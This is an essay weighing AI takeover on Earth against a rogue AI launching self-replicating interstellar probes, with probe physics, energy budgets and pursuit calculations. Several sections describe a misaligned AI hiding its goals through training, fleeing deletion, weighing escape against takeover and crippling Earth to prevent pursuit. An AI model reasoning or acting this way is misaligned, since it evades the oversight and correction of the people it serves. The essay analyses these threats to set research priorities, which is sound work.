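# Preventing rogue interstellar AI launches or preventing AI takeover on Earth: how to set priorities

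## What are the two dangers, and what is at stake in each?

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over human affairs on Earth. A rogue launch is a narrower event in which an AI that no human authority controls sends self-replicating probes to other stars. Writers on the long-term future have discussed takeover at length but rogue launches mostly in passing. The two dangers overlap because an AI that controlled Earth could launch such probes too, and this overlap causes much of the difficulty in setting priorities between them.

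William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse summarise the takeover argument in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI systems that can outsmart people and that together have far more capacity for thought than humanity. Many of these systems will pursue goals. Where those goals conflict with human interests, the systems may prefer to hold all the control, and may act to get it. Developers today correct a model when a human evaluator catches it misbehaving, which works only as long as the evaluator can tell. A more capable system could behave well through training, wait, and copy itself widely before anyone found out. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that leading experts consider the risk substantial and that no solution is widely agreed on. No step of the argument involves space travel. The lives and freedom of everyone on Earth are at stake, as is humanity's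 say over whatever comes later.

### Why one probe could matter

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that uses material at its destination to build copies of itself and send them on. The idea of self-copying machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts that the physicist Frank Tipler used it in 1980 to argue that intelligent aliens do not exist, because if they did, their probes would have spread everywhere by now.

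Because probes can copy themselves, launching just one could have effects far out of proportion to its cost. If every probe made two working copies, the newest generation after 38 rounds would number about 275 billion, more than the roughly 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. Breakdowns would slow the expansion, but it would continue as long as probes replicated faster than they failed, according to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025).

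Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how far such a process could go. They were interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a universe with so many planets shows no sign of other civilisations. They distinguish the replicator, which copies itself, from the probe, which is the replicator plus its rockets and other equipment. Their upper limit on the replicator's size comes from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, which weighs 500 tons and takes 500 years to copy itself. Their working figure is 30 grams, which they support with an example from biology. An acorn can weigh as little as a gram, and it is effectively a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. This is a good argument that physics permits a small replicator, but it doesn't show how to build one, and they concede that no engineering path yet leads to the tiniest designs in the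 literature.

Older models of galactic settlement had probes hop from star to star. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, a single origin launches probes directly at every galaxy within range. It sends two per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 99% of light speed, because a speck of dust can destroy a craft at that speed. Each probe that arrives builds a Dyson swarm (a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star) and launches more probes at the stars around it. Two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star, and with 30-gram replicators the first round of launches takes at most six hours of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg do not discuss rogue AI, but their model implies that an AI in a hurry to leave would not need to launch so many probes. One working probe at an uninhabited star could build the industry it needed there, with nobody nearby to oppose it.

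Whether anyone can build such a machine is less certain than the arithmetic. Nick Beckstead reviewed the prospects for settling other stars and found no book or scientific paper that argued against it in principle. Of the four people he interviewed, only the novelist Charles Stross was pessimistic, and even he thought settlement likely if advanced AI and robotics arrived. Beckstead acknowledges that this pattern may partly be explained by enthusiasts writing most of the literature. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* goes further and claims that large self-replicating probes are within immediate human capacities. The hardware behind such optimism is modest so far. Centauri Dreams quotes the engineer Alex Ellery, who argues that self-replicating probes are imminent. His evidence includes 3D-printed electric motors, but a motor is only one of the components that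 such a probe would have to make.

The empty sky is a further reason for doubt. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extended the argument from one galaxy to the whole cosmos, using a simple model with three inputs: how often a wave of probes starts, how fast it moves, and when in cosmic history the first waves begin. According to Centauri Dreams, one origin per 240,000 galaxies would have filled half the universe by now, even at a tenth of light speed. Astronomers see no sign of this, and the model needs a starting rate of about 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years to fit that observation. Technological civilisations may almost never arise, in which case the empty sky is not evidence about a launch from Earth. Or probes may be much harder to build than they look, which would make a rogue launch less likely to work. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations.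 The evidence is weaker still because observers can only arise where no wave has passed.

### How much of the universe is within reach

The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that something leaving Earth now could ever reach, given the speed of light and cosmic expansion. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls it the affectable universe and calculates its size from the standard model of cosmology. In that model the space between groups of galaxies stretches at an accelerating rate, so a ray of light makes less and less headway against the background of galaxies as time goes on. Measured in today's distances, light released at the Big Bang could cover 62.9 billion light years in the whole of future time. It has covered 46.4 billion of them already. The remainder is the radius of the reachable universe:

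62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light years

That sphere holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe today.

The reachable region is also shrinking, though slowly. Each year it loses about three galaxies and one part in five billion of its volume. Waiting a million years would put roughly 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, waiting 100 million years about 2%, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain within reach, because gravity binds them together. Ord concludes that waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even one part in five billion. Humanity therefore loses almost nothing by taking its time, provided that nothing else leaves first and claims the galaxies.

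Speed matters far more than the date of departure. A craft that holds a constant fraction *f* of light speed gets *f* times as far as light would, so it can reach *f*³ of the volume that light could. At a tenth of light speed, that is one thousandth. The probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation reach less than this because they coast, and cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting craft. Ord notes that coasting can cut the distance by as much as half. A replicating probe can return to full speed by stopping at a galaxy on the way and building a new launcher.

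The table shows the difference this makes. The galaxy counts come from Armstrong and Sandberg. The shares are rough calculations from the two papers' distances and Ord's cube rule, and appear in neither paper.

| Launch speed | Galaxies reached, coasting (Armstrong and Sandberg) | Share of reachable volume, coasting | Share if probes keep up their speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 116 million | about 1.5% | about 12.5% |
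| 80% of light speed | 762 million | about 10% | about 51% |
| 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion | about 50% | about 97% |

Even the fastest of these probes reaches only about a fifth of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's count. Coasting explains part of the gap. Most of the rest arises because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, which gives them less than half of Ord's galaxy density. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a round figure between these two estimates, 10 billion reachable galaxies.

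All of these numbers depend on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate. Measurements fit that assumption, but Ord stresses that cosmologists cannot yet exclude the alternatives. Without acceleration, there might be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies, in which case it would make little sense to speak of a share of them.

The lost share is the fraction of the reachable universe that humanity and its chosen successors could no longer use after a given event. A probe can reach a galaxy without causing its loss, since it may be unable to keep others out. Faster probes may also overtake a slow one. Even at light speed, reaching half of the reachable galaxies would take about 30 billion years.

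### Four cases to keep apart

Suppose first that an AI takes control of the Earth but launches no probes. The share of the stars lost to humanity may still approach 100%, because people who do not govern their own planet cannot choose to settle any other. They would have to regain control of the Earth first. Rules about rocket launches would not address this danger.

In a takeover followed by a launch, the AI takes control of Earth and then sends out probes. The launch adds little to humanity's loss, because the takeover has already deprived humans of the stars. It may end a last hope of recovery, though, and what the probes do on arrival may matter a great deal morally. Space controls would be of little use here too, because the AI would run the radars, the launch sites and the licensing office, so preventing this outcome requires preventing the takeover.

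In a launch without takeover, human governments still run the Earth, but an AI outside their control sends out an interstellar probe. The AI might have escaped from its developer, or it might have judged the Earth too well defended to seize. People would keep their lives and institutions but lose some part of everything beyond the Solar System. This is the only case in which a rogue launch adds a risk beyond those of takeover, and the only one in which monitoring and restricting launches might help even if every other safeguard had failed. Alignment work, meaning research on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, would also reduce the risk, because an AI with those goals has no motive to launch a probe without its makers' knowledge.

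People might also launch the probes themselves. Olson, in *Cosmic expansion is a given. Who inherits the cosmos is not*, imagines someone pushing a button late this century and filling the Milky Way with life in less than a million years. A company or a state could do this with an entirely obedient AI on board. Launch controls would apply to them too, but the dispute would be about which humans get the stars, and some such launches might be welcome. In a borderline case, people authorise a probe and its AI abandons their instructions after departure. This belongs with the human launches because a licensing system would have approved the probe, and the remedy lies in the design of the AI. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a related measure, superintelligent surveillance aboard every craft, to prevent what it calls "galactic anarchy".

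Leaving human launches aside, a little notation guards against double counting. Let *T* be the probability of an AI takeover, and let *R* be the probability of a rogue launch if no takeover happens. The probability of at least one of the two disasters is then

*T* + (1 − *T*) × *R*

Launches that follow a takeover are part of *T*. Space controls could not prevent the losses from these launches, so counting them in the case for controls would overstate the benefit. The controls mainly affect *R*. They could also affect *T* if a launch came first and led to a takeover later, for instance if an AI built up its strength away from Earth and then returned. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar path to dominance for countries and companies that seize resources in the Solar System ahead of their rivals.

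### Who has compared them

Few authors have compared the two dangers. Ord covers the cosmology and Armstrong and Sandberg the engineering, but neither paper discusses what a hostile AI might do with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss AI takeover and space governance (the laws, licences, treaties and norms that regulate activity beyond the atmosphere) in one essay, but as separate "grand challenges", and they do not say how to divide effort between them. On space, they are mostly concerned with human rivals. MacAskill's later essay, *How to make the future better*, has the same focus. He notes that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System, and worries about how countries, companies and individuals will divide them. Moorhouse's earlier profile, *Space governance* (2022), mentions that transformative AI could both help with governing space and complicate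 it.

Jordan Stone, who writes on the risks of space settlement, comes closest to addressing this choice directly. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) lists self-replicating machines among the things that could destroy a galactic civilisation. A follow-up post, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, describes a self-replicating craft armed with interstellar lasers and carrying an evil superintelligence. Stone thinks defence against it might be easy unless someone released it into uninhabited space and it had time to grow, which is what a rogue launch would involve. Stone still names AI alignment, together with general efforts to put the world on a good path, as the most tractable work to do now, because any detailed plan for the galaxy made today would probably be bad and an aligned superintelligence would replace it anyway. That favours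 putting effort into the Earth first. But Stone is judging a wide range of speculative dangers, including faster-than-light travel and vacuum collapse, and does not compare alignment with monitoring launches.

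## Could an AI launch probes without first taking over the Earth?

To send a working probe to another star, an AI would need a machine that can copy itself, energy to bring it up to speed, a way to stop at the far end, and the industry to build all of these. An AI that governed the Earth could order them built, but one that people were trying to control would have to get them while others ran the power stations, factories and launch sites. Whether it could depends mostly on the mass of the smallest machine that can build an industry out of raw rock, which nobody knows.

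### What one launch costs

A craft of mass *m* moving at a fraction *f* of light speed has a kinetic energy of

(γ − 1) × *m* × *c*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *f*²)

A kilogram moving at half the speed of light (γ ≈ 1.155) has about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules of kinetic energy, roughly the yield of a three-megaton bomb. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, according to Ellery in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, so that kilogram's kinetic energy equals about 12 minutes of the world's energy use.

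The 30-gram replicator in Armstrong and Sandberg's model would need as much energy as humanity uses in 21 seconds, or as much as a one-gigawatt power station produces in five days. A company or an AI with access to money could buy that much. Robert Freitas's 1980 design, however, delivers a seed factory of 443 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 500. At the same speed, the factory would need about ten years of humanity's energy use.

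Neither figure includes braking. A launcher at home can accelerate the craft, but the craft has to carry whatever it needs to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg mention sails that would drag against a galaxy's magnetic field, but they consider these too speculative and count only rockets. Rockets need a lot of fuel for this because they must also slow down the fuel they have not yet burned.

The table shows the effect at half light speed. The launch masses for the 30-gram replicator come from Armstrong and Sandberg. The other figures are calculations that scale those masses up in proportion and use Ellery's figure for world energy use. They assume a perfect launcher and exclude the energy needed to make antimatter.

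| Way of stopping | Launch mass, 30-gram replicator | World energy use | Launch mass, 443-tonne factory | World energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 g | 21 seconds | 443 tonnes | 10 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 79 g | 55 seconds | 1,170 tonnes | 26 years |
| Fusion rocket | 20 kg | 4 hours | 298,000 tonnes | 6,600 years |
| Fission rocket | 31 tonnes | 250 days | 459 million tonnes | 10 million years |

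Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a real launcher wastes up to half its energy. A loss of half would double every time in the table. The most efficient braking methods are also the least available. Physicists can make antimatter only in trace amounts, and nobody has built a fusion rocket. Fission is the only reaction on the list that engineers already run routinely, but a craft that brakes with it would have a mass of 31 tonnes for a 30-gram payload.

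An AI could use far less energy by sending its probes more slowly. At a tenth of light speed, the energy per kilogram falls about thirtyfold, and the mass of the brakes falls by much more, because the fuel needed for braking grows exponentially with the probe's speed. By Armstrong and Sandberg's rocket formula, Freitas's factory with fusion brakes would then weigh about 1,460 tonnes at launch and require one year of world energy use instead of 6,600. It would reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, in about 44 years, and its descendants could leave there at full speed.

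An AI would still need a way to deliver the energy to the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a coilgun, a long barrel of electromagnets. The barrel's length is the probe's energy per kilogram divided by its acceleration, so even at a million times Earth's gravity, a coilgun for half light speed would have to be 1.4 million kilometres long, nearly four times the distance to the Moon. For a tenth of light speed, it would be about 46,000 kilometres. Lasers or particle beams would not need a barrel. Breakthrough Starshot, a privately funded project, planned to push tiny sails with a ground-based laser array, but an AI could hardly assemble an array that powerful in hiding.

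The remaining option is a rocket that carries fuel for both speeding up and slowing down. At a tenth of light speed, the same formula gives about 4,800 tonnes for Freitas's factory with fusion engines. That figure is surely too optimistic about the engines. The usual benchmark for a fusion craft is Daedalus, a British design study from the 1970s. According to Centauri Dreams, Daedalus had an initial mass of 54,000 tons, and the design had no way of stopping. Ellery puts its helium-3 fuel at 20,000 tonnes and estimates that a braking stage would multiply this by 38. Robots would have to mine the fuel from Jupiter's atmosphere.

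Whether a small actor could launch a probe depends on the minimum mass of the replicator. If it is 30 grams, a company could supply the energy, and the obstacles are building the launcher and slowing the probe down at its destination. If it is hundreds of tonnes, a launch takes the resources of a civilisation, and an AI that controlled those would probably have taken over already.

### How small could a replicator be?

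The case for 30 grams begins with data storage. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a diamond made of two carbon isotopes could hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram, and that DNA holds nearly 10²¹. A few grams of either would hold the AI's program and all its blueprints.

Running a mind takes more hardware than storing one. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) extrapolated the growth of computing power and estimated that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s. That is around a million times more than Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg rely on the principle that engineers can eventually match whatever nature does. By that principle, the weight could eventually fall between the two estimates, since a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms. An acorn grows into a tree without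 a brain, but it has soil, rain and air.

A probe might avoid the problem by carrying its AI as inert data and running a much simpler program until it had built solar collectors and computers at its destination. Whether this would work depends on how much intelligence the first steps require. Hein and Baxter distinguish an "Explorer", which carries out a pre-planned mission, from a "Founder", which builds on a large scale from local materials. On their measure, an Explorer's performance falls towards zero as its surroundings become less like those it trained on. A replicator that has to extract metals from an asteroid nobody has seen up close looks more like a Founder. AI has become far better at handling novelty since 2018, so the weight of the hardware is a bigger obstacle than the software.

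Ellery starts from a much heavier and more specific design, a 10-tonne seed factory on the Moon. Every six months, each factory makes two copies of itself and keeps working, so the number of factories triples with each generation. After 13 generations, or six and a half years, there are about 1.5 million of them. Thorium reactors built from lunar materials supply 3 trillion watts, and the factories produce 90 million tonnes of goods a year, more than the annual steel production of the United States. An industry of that size could build even a heavy interstellar craft.

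An AI would not have to launch a 443-tonne factory from Earth if it could land a 10-tonne self-replicating seed on the Moon, a little more than an Apollo lander weighed at touchdown. The seed would then have to grow undisturbed for several years. On this route, the mass that matters is that of the first replicator to leave Earth, and the craft that eventually departs for another star can be almost any size.

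The six-month cycle is a projection, and no one has yet built a machine that copies itself from raw minerals. Ellery's group has worked on extracting aluminium from imitation lunar soil. He also proposes to 3D-print neural-network circuits, because a conventional chip factory would not fit into 10 tonnes. The hard part is making the factory fully self-sufficient. The Moon has no concentrated deposits of the tungsten, nickel and cobalt in his design, so they would have to come from asteroids. A factory that could make 99% of its own parts would still depend on deliveries of the last 1%, and as long as those came from Earth, people could cut them off.

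### Stone's three stages

Jordan Stone, a visiting scholar at Forethought, also bases a model on this kind of growth. He divides the competition for the long-term future into three stages. In stage one, somebody may come to dominate the Earth's resources, most likely by controlling the most capable AI or by mastering self-replicating machines. If nobody does, stage two is a competition to build a Dyson swarm around the Sun and collect most of the Solar System's energy. If several powers end up sharing the Sun, stage three is a race to settle the galaxy. The winner at any stage could be a country, a company, a small group or an AI.

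A central question for stage two is how long a swarm would take to build. Armstrong and Sandberg modelled building one by dismantling Mercury. The process begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A tenth of the energy is used to launch rock into space, where factories turn half of it into new collectors. These beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock. They allow five years for a load of rock to become a working collector. Even with that delay, Mercury is fully dismantled in their model after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years. The finished swarm covers about 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, so each five-year cycle has to multiply the collecting area by hundreds.

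Stone thinks asteroids are a likelier source of material than Mercury. He expects construction to begin between 2035 and 2060 and to take between 20 and 60 years. Because growth compounds, a small head start can become a large lead. In his model, the leader's collecting area grows about eightyfold in the first four years of feedback. If the leader had begun with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. Someone might also have built closer to the Sun, blocking latecomers' sunlight. *How to make the future better* puts the possible gain at about a billion times the solar energy that reaches Earth, enough to outgrow every rival without fighting them.

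Stone then imagines two actors who both want the whole universe. One heads straight for Alpha Centauri to build a Dyson swarm there, while the other stays and builds one around the Sun. Stone expects the one who stays to win. The traveller has no swarm to power its launch, so it must either use ordinary rockets, which would probably take around a century, or ride a laser beam. Its rival could block the beam during acceleration, or wait and block it when the craft needed it to slow down, so that the craft overshot its target. Meanwhile, the rival would be expanding its swarm around the Sun, and could soon send out faster probes in far greater numbers and stop anyone else from leaving.

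This is a good argument about how to win a race, but it applies less well to an AI that expects its operators to delete it next month. Such an AI needs only to survive, and one foothold at another star might be enough. The argument also assumes a heavy craft. If 30-gram replicators were possible, one might be on its way long before anyone had a swarm that could stop it. Stone's reasoning does suggest that the danger would last for a limited period, because an unauthorised launch would become much harder once people or AI systems loyal to them controlled a large share of the Sun's energy.

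Stone guesses that the long-term future is about 70% settled in stage one and 30% in stage two, with almost nothing left for stage three. These figures describe when the outcome gets decided, whoever decides it, and are not probabilities of takeover and rogue launch. An AI that won stage two could dictate terms to everyone on Earth, which would amount to a takeover by way of space. A rogue launch that leaves human government in place belongs in stage three, where Stone sees almost nothing at stake. He acknowledges that this may be a minority view, and that MacAskill and Moorhouse appear to attach more importance to races for other stars.

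Others doubt that stage two matters much either. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had argued earlier that an actor with more than half of the world's resources could keep pulling further ahead of everyone else if it stopped trading with them. In reply to Stone, he guessed that Earth's economy can still grow by so many orders of magnitude that one actor could gain a decisive advantage without leaving the planet. Another objection is that anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably build it on Earth too. Every power with the technology would then be expanding as fast as it could, so no rival would get a year's head start. Stone answered that a weaker power might give up on the race on Earth and put all its resources into space, but he accepted that stage two might not matter very much. If Davidson is right, even more of the future depends on who controls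 the Earth, which strengthens the case for preventing takeover first.

Critics disagree about whether Stone's construction times are too long or too short. Stone acknowledged to a reader that his range of 20 to 60 years was a subjective opinion, based partly on his unpublished reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model. He now suspects that advanced robots could make a collector in days or weeks, in which case the limit might be a scarce material such as argon for the thrusters. One critic calculated that a colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month would grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years, if waste heat were no obstacle. Another thought the timetable fanciful, arguing that today's separate, poorly funded projects are nowhere near producing a factory that runs itself in deep space, and that building one would take an effort larger than Apollo, which nobody could keep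 secret. The sceptic's view is more convincing for the next few years, since no part of the loop yet runs without people. The faster estimates become relevant once AI can do the engineering, which an AI capable of a rogue launch could do by definition.

### An AI that is losing on Earth

The best reason to worry about a launch without a takeover is that an AI might attempt a launch after failing to take over. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a self-described short draft, describes a version of this scenario. Suppose several very capable AI systems exist and none has disarmed the others. The friendly ones obey companies, armies or governments that have no interest in settling space, or no mandate to do it. A hostile one leaves Earth and finds the rest of the Solar System unclaimed. It could eventually build a laser with a beam wider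 than the Earth, or steer a large asteroid towards the planet, and defenders who had stayed on Earth could stop neither. The draft concludes more generally that defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon an enemy could build from whatever they have left unclaimed.

A reader replied that Earth would have the early advantage, because a giant laser in space would be thin and fragile, and a cheap projectile might wreck it long before it was finished. The author largely agreed but thought that the AI could go further out. Sunlight at Jupiter is about 27 times weaker than at Earth, though, so an AI hiding there would grow slowly or need nuclear fuel. Another star offers both safety and full sunlight, but the journey would take decades. Interstellar flight is therefore a more natural choice for an AI that is fleeing than for the conquering AI Stone describes.

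The danger from space would also take time to develop, because hardware already in orbit would not be enough. Stone concluded in a 2026 study that space assets could not by themselves give an AI durable control of the Earth. An AI in an orbital data centre would have computers but no mines or factories. It would be better placed if people had already built a lunar or asteroid mining industry that it could steal instead of building its own.

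More hopefully, AI that people could trust to run industry and security might expand into space first, leaving any later hostile system with too few resources to catch up. But many people would find a vast machine-run industry beyond the Earth terrifying, whatever its makers promised, and an AI that respected their wishes would have to wait for permission. A long wait would prolong the condition the draft warns about, an empty Solar System.

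Much depends on which ability AI develops first. Seizing power on Earth might require persuasion, hacking and control of robots or weapons, while a launch requires a complete industrial chain that works without human help. If takeover is easier, the struggle for control of Earth will usually be over by the time any AI can build a probe. A rogue launch without takeover would then require defences that can stop a very capable AI from taking power but not from launching a seed factory. This is possible, since defenders may have spent years guarding power grids, laboratories and data centres while giving little thought to the cargo of a lunar lander.

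### Would an AI rather leave?

People usually argue that a superintelligent AI would use the Earth's resources first because they are easier to get. Mining companies dig in Australia, for example, even though the asteroid belt is full of metal. Some people find comfort in the idea that an AI would leave instead, because space has far more matter and energy than the Earth and a machine does not need air. An AI could get to space more easily than people can, but it could also mine the Earth more easily, so its advantage in space is no reason to start there.

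Software can run in two places at once, so an AI could send a copy of itself to Alpha Centauri without giving up anything on Earth. It might spare the Earth because the planet holds only a tiny part of the Solar System's resources, or because it found living things interesting, but neither motive offers much protection. People have wiped out many species without wishing them harm, by changing their habitats.

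The choice becomes real when an AI has only one chance, for instance because any bold move would expose it. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt at takeover succeeds, *q* the probability that a launch succeeds, and *s* the share of what the AI wants that a successful launch would secure, where a successful takeover would secure all of it. If failure means deletion, leaving is the better bet when

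*q* × *s* > *p*

As a purely illustrative example, an AI might have a 40% chance of launching probes successfully, and a successful launch might gain it 20% of what a takeover would. Leaving would then be worth 8% of a successful takeover, so the AI would try to take over if its chance of success were 30%, but leave if it were 5%.

The share *s* depends heavily on the AI's goals. For an AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible, *s* would depend on whether people could overtake its probes or drive them out, and so on how well a newcomer can defend a star system. An AI that would be content with one star could get nearly everything it wanted from a single launch. For an AI whose goals concerned something on Earth, such as a company's profits or its own score on a task, *s* would be close to zero, and it would have no reason to leave. Developers train today's systems almost entirely on tasks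 that concern things on Earth, which is some evidence that AIs would not want to leave by default, although nobody can be sure what goals a much more capable system would end up with.

Leaving would also turn humanity into an enemy that could draw on the Sun's energy. An AI that planned ahead would see that humanity might chase its probes or build a rival AI to do so, which would give it a reason to cripple the Earth as it left. The more it feared pursuit, the stronger that reason would be.

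The inequality also implies that better security on Earth can make an AI prefer launching probes to attempting a takeover, because it lowers *p* and may not change *q*. In the example, measures that cut the chance of takeover from 30% to 5% would prevent most takeovers, but they would also make an AI that would have attempted one prefer to launch probes. Alignment work does not have this side effect, since it removes the motive for both.

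## Is the first launch a point of no return?

A point of no return is the moment after which no available action can recover a substantial part of a loss. A rogue launch would be one only if four conditions held: the probes survived the journey and built copies of themselves on arrival, nobody could overtake them, they could defend the star systems they reached against later arrivals, and no later bargain could win back much of what they had taken. These conditions will tend to hold or fail together, because an AI that can build very fast probes can probably also build reliable and well-defended ones.

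### Would the probes work?

A fast probe has to get past the dust between the stars. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, works out roughly how many probes a launch needs if one of them is to arrive:

e^(*σ* × *L* × *ρ*)

Here *σ* is the probe's frontal area, *L* is the distance, and *ρ* is the number of dangerous dust grains per unit of volume. Because the number of probes needed grows exponentially, there are few intermediate cases. A few probes are enough on a short or clean route, but even an enormous fleet might fail on a long and dusty one.

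Dust makes crossing the Milky Way harder than making a short trip to a neighbouring star or travelling through the clean space between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg consider a probe that exposes only one square centimetre to the dust and can survive the equivalent of a grenade blast. Even so, they concede that launching probes at other galaxies directly from the Sun may be unfeasible. They suggest staging posts a few thousand parsecs (roughly 10,000 light years) outside the Milky Way. The detour is trivial on a cosmic scale, but it would give faster craft thousands of years to catch up.

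Sending spare probes helps against dust but not against a design mistake, because every copy would share it. An AI could look for such mistakes by first testing a replicator on an asteroid, though somebody might notice.

Copying errors are a separate and long-standing worry. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no prudent civilisation would build self-replicating probes. A faulty copy might attack its makers, or ignore limits on its numbers and convert the whole galaxy into more probes. Frank Tipler had already conceded the danger in 1980, but he pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. They could design the probe so that any faulty copy would never function.

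Keith Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, sides with Tipler. He suggests that a simple checksum might be enough, a short number calculated from the probe's instructions that no longer matches if the instructions change. He also compares probe replication with cell division. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, one per star. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. Wiley concludes that the risk of a "cancer" among the probes would be about one hundred-thousandth of one person's risk, even without any clever engineering.

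That figure depends on a probe copying itself as reliably as a cell does, which nobody has evidence for. A cell divides inside a body that supplies everything it needs, whereas a probe has to smelt unfamiliar rock. A checksum can confirm that the probe's instructions are intact, but not that it has built the furnace properly. Wiley's argument about slow corruption over time is stronger, because errors accumulate from one generation to the next and Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme needs only two or three generations.

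Built-in limits also depend on the builder's intentions. Wiley's closest scenario to a rogue launch is one in which somebody malevolent releases a runaway probe on purpose, but he sets it aside because neither side in the debate had it in mind. An AI that wanted its goals to survive would have good reason to use Tipler's error checking but no reason to cap the number of copies. Limits would be more useful in replicators that people build for mining or exploration, since an AI might steal one of those instead of designing its own.

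In 2005 the astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed that errors in copying would produce mutant probes that preyed on healthy ones and slowed their spread. Wiley replies that predators would struggle to catch healthy probes, because they could not easily chase one through space at a tenth of light speed and would have to stop and replicate as often as their prey. At most they would leave a "predator shadow", a region beyond the place where they arose that healthy probes never reached. Confining the whole expansion would take many separate mutations all around its origin. A rogue launch is most likely to fail by itself at the first star, where one untested machine has to build an industry with no help.

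### Could anyone overtake them?

Suppose a probe leaves at speed *v*₁, and a faster pursuer leaves *T* years later at speed *v*₂. Ignore cosmic expansion for now, along with any stops to replicate. The probe takes *d*/*v*₁ years to cover a distance *d*, and the pursuer gets there *T* + *d*/*v*₂ years after the first launch. Setting the two equal gives the distance at which the pursuer draws level:

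*d* = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × *T* / (*v*₂ − *v*₁)

Sandberg uses the same condition to decide when would-be settlers should wait for better engines. The table applies it to a pursuer that leaves 50 years late. The delay and speeds are illustrative. The star counts are rough and assume one star per 250 cubic light years and, for the last row, a galactic disc 1,000 light years thick.

| Probe's speed | Pursuer's speed | Distance at which they draw level | Time since first launch | Stars within that distance |
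|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 99% | 5.6 light years | 56 years | 3 |
| 50% | 99% | about 50 light years | 101 years | about 2,000 |
| 99% | 99.9% | about 5,500 light years | 5,550 years | about 400 million |

An AI that launches with immature technology can secure only its immediate neighbourhood. Even 400 million stars are less than 0.2% of the Milky Way, which is one of some 20 billion reachable galaxies. Over longer distances, a head start gives almost no advantage over a faster rival. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a probe that leaves a year late can catch up by travelling faster by one billionth of light speed.

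However, the distance *d* grows without limit as *v*₂ approaches *v*₁, so a pursuer can catch the AI's probes only if it can travel faster than they do. Nothing can exceed light speed, and the practical limit may be lower. At 87% of light speed, by Sandberg's figures, interstellar gas would strike the front of a probe with about 46 kilowatts per square metre, or roughly 34 times the intensity of sunlight at the Earth. If the AI's probes already travelled at the highest speed that any material could survive, a pursuer could not close the gap even with a thousand times more energy.

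Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, consider the same contest between criminals and the police. They expect fugitives in deep space either to flee at a significant fraction of light speed or to spread out en masse and claim as many resources as possible. Because the universe is expanding, fugitives can escape permanently by settling in galaxies that their pursuers can no longer reach. But at Ord's rate of about three galaxies a year, a 50-year head start at light speed would put only about 150 galaxies beyond pursuit.

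To stop a probe, pursuers would also have to reach its destination first and be ready to meet it, because craft can hardly fight at such speeds in empty space. They might not know where it was going. Sandberg shows that when two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins everywhere, because it can send a faster probe to every target its rival picks. The poorer group does better with secrecy, an early start and a short list of targets. An AI on the run would be the poorer group, and people might have to cover every nearby star to be sure of stopping it.

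### What happens when the first probe stops

The formula above leaves out the main purpose of a self-replicating probe, which is to stop somewhere and build. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would reach Alpha Centauri after 44 years. A pursuer launched 50 years after the probe would arrive about 11 years after it did, and by then the AI might be building much faster craft.

Sandberg gives an example of how valuable such a stop can be. One group begins with 80% of a solar system's resources and sends its probes straight to a target 200 light years away. They travel at 83% of light speed and take 240 years. The other group can reach only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years by the direct route. If it settles nearby stars first and uses their resources for the final leg, it can arrive after 214 years. The stopover has to last at least 7 years to gather enough energy, and no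 more than 40, or the first group's lead becomes too great.

Both an AI at Alpha Centauri and people around the Sun could use this strategy. To reach Alpha Centauri before the AI, a pursuer travelling at 99% of light speed would have to leave within 39 years of a probe travelling at 10%, or within about four years of one travelling at 50%. If the AI's probe were travelling at 99%, a pursuer at 99.9% would have to leave within about two weeks.

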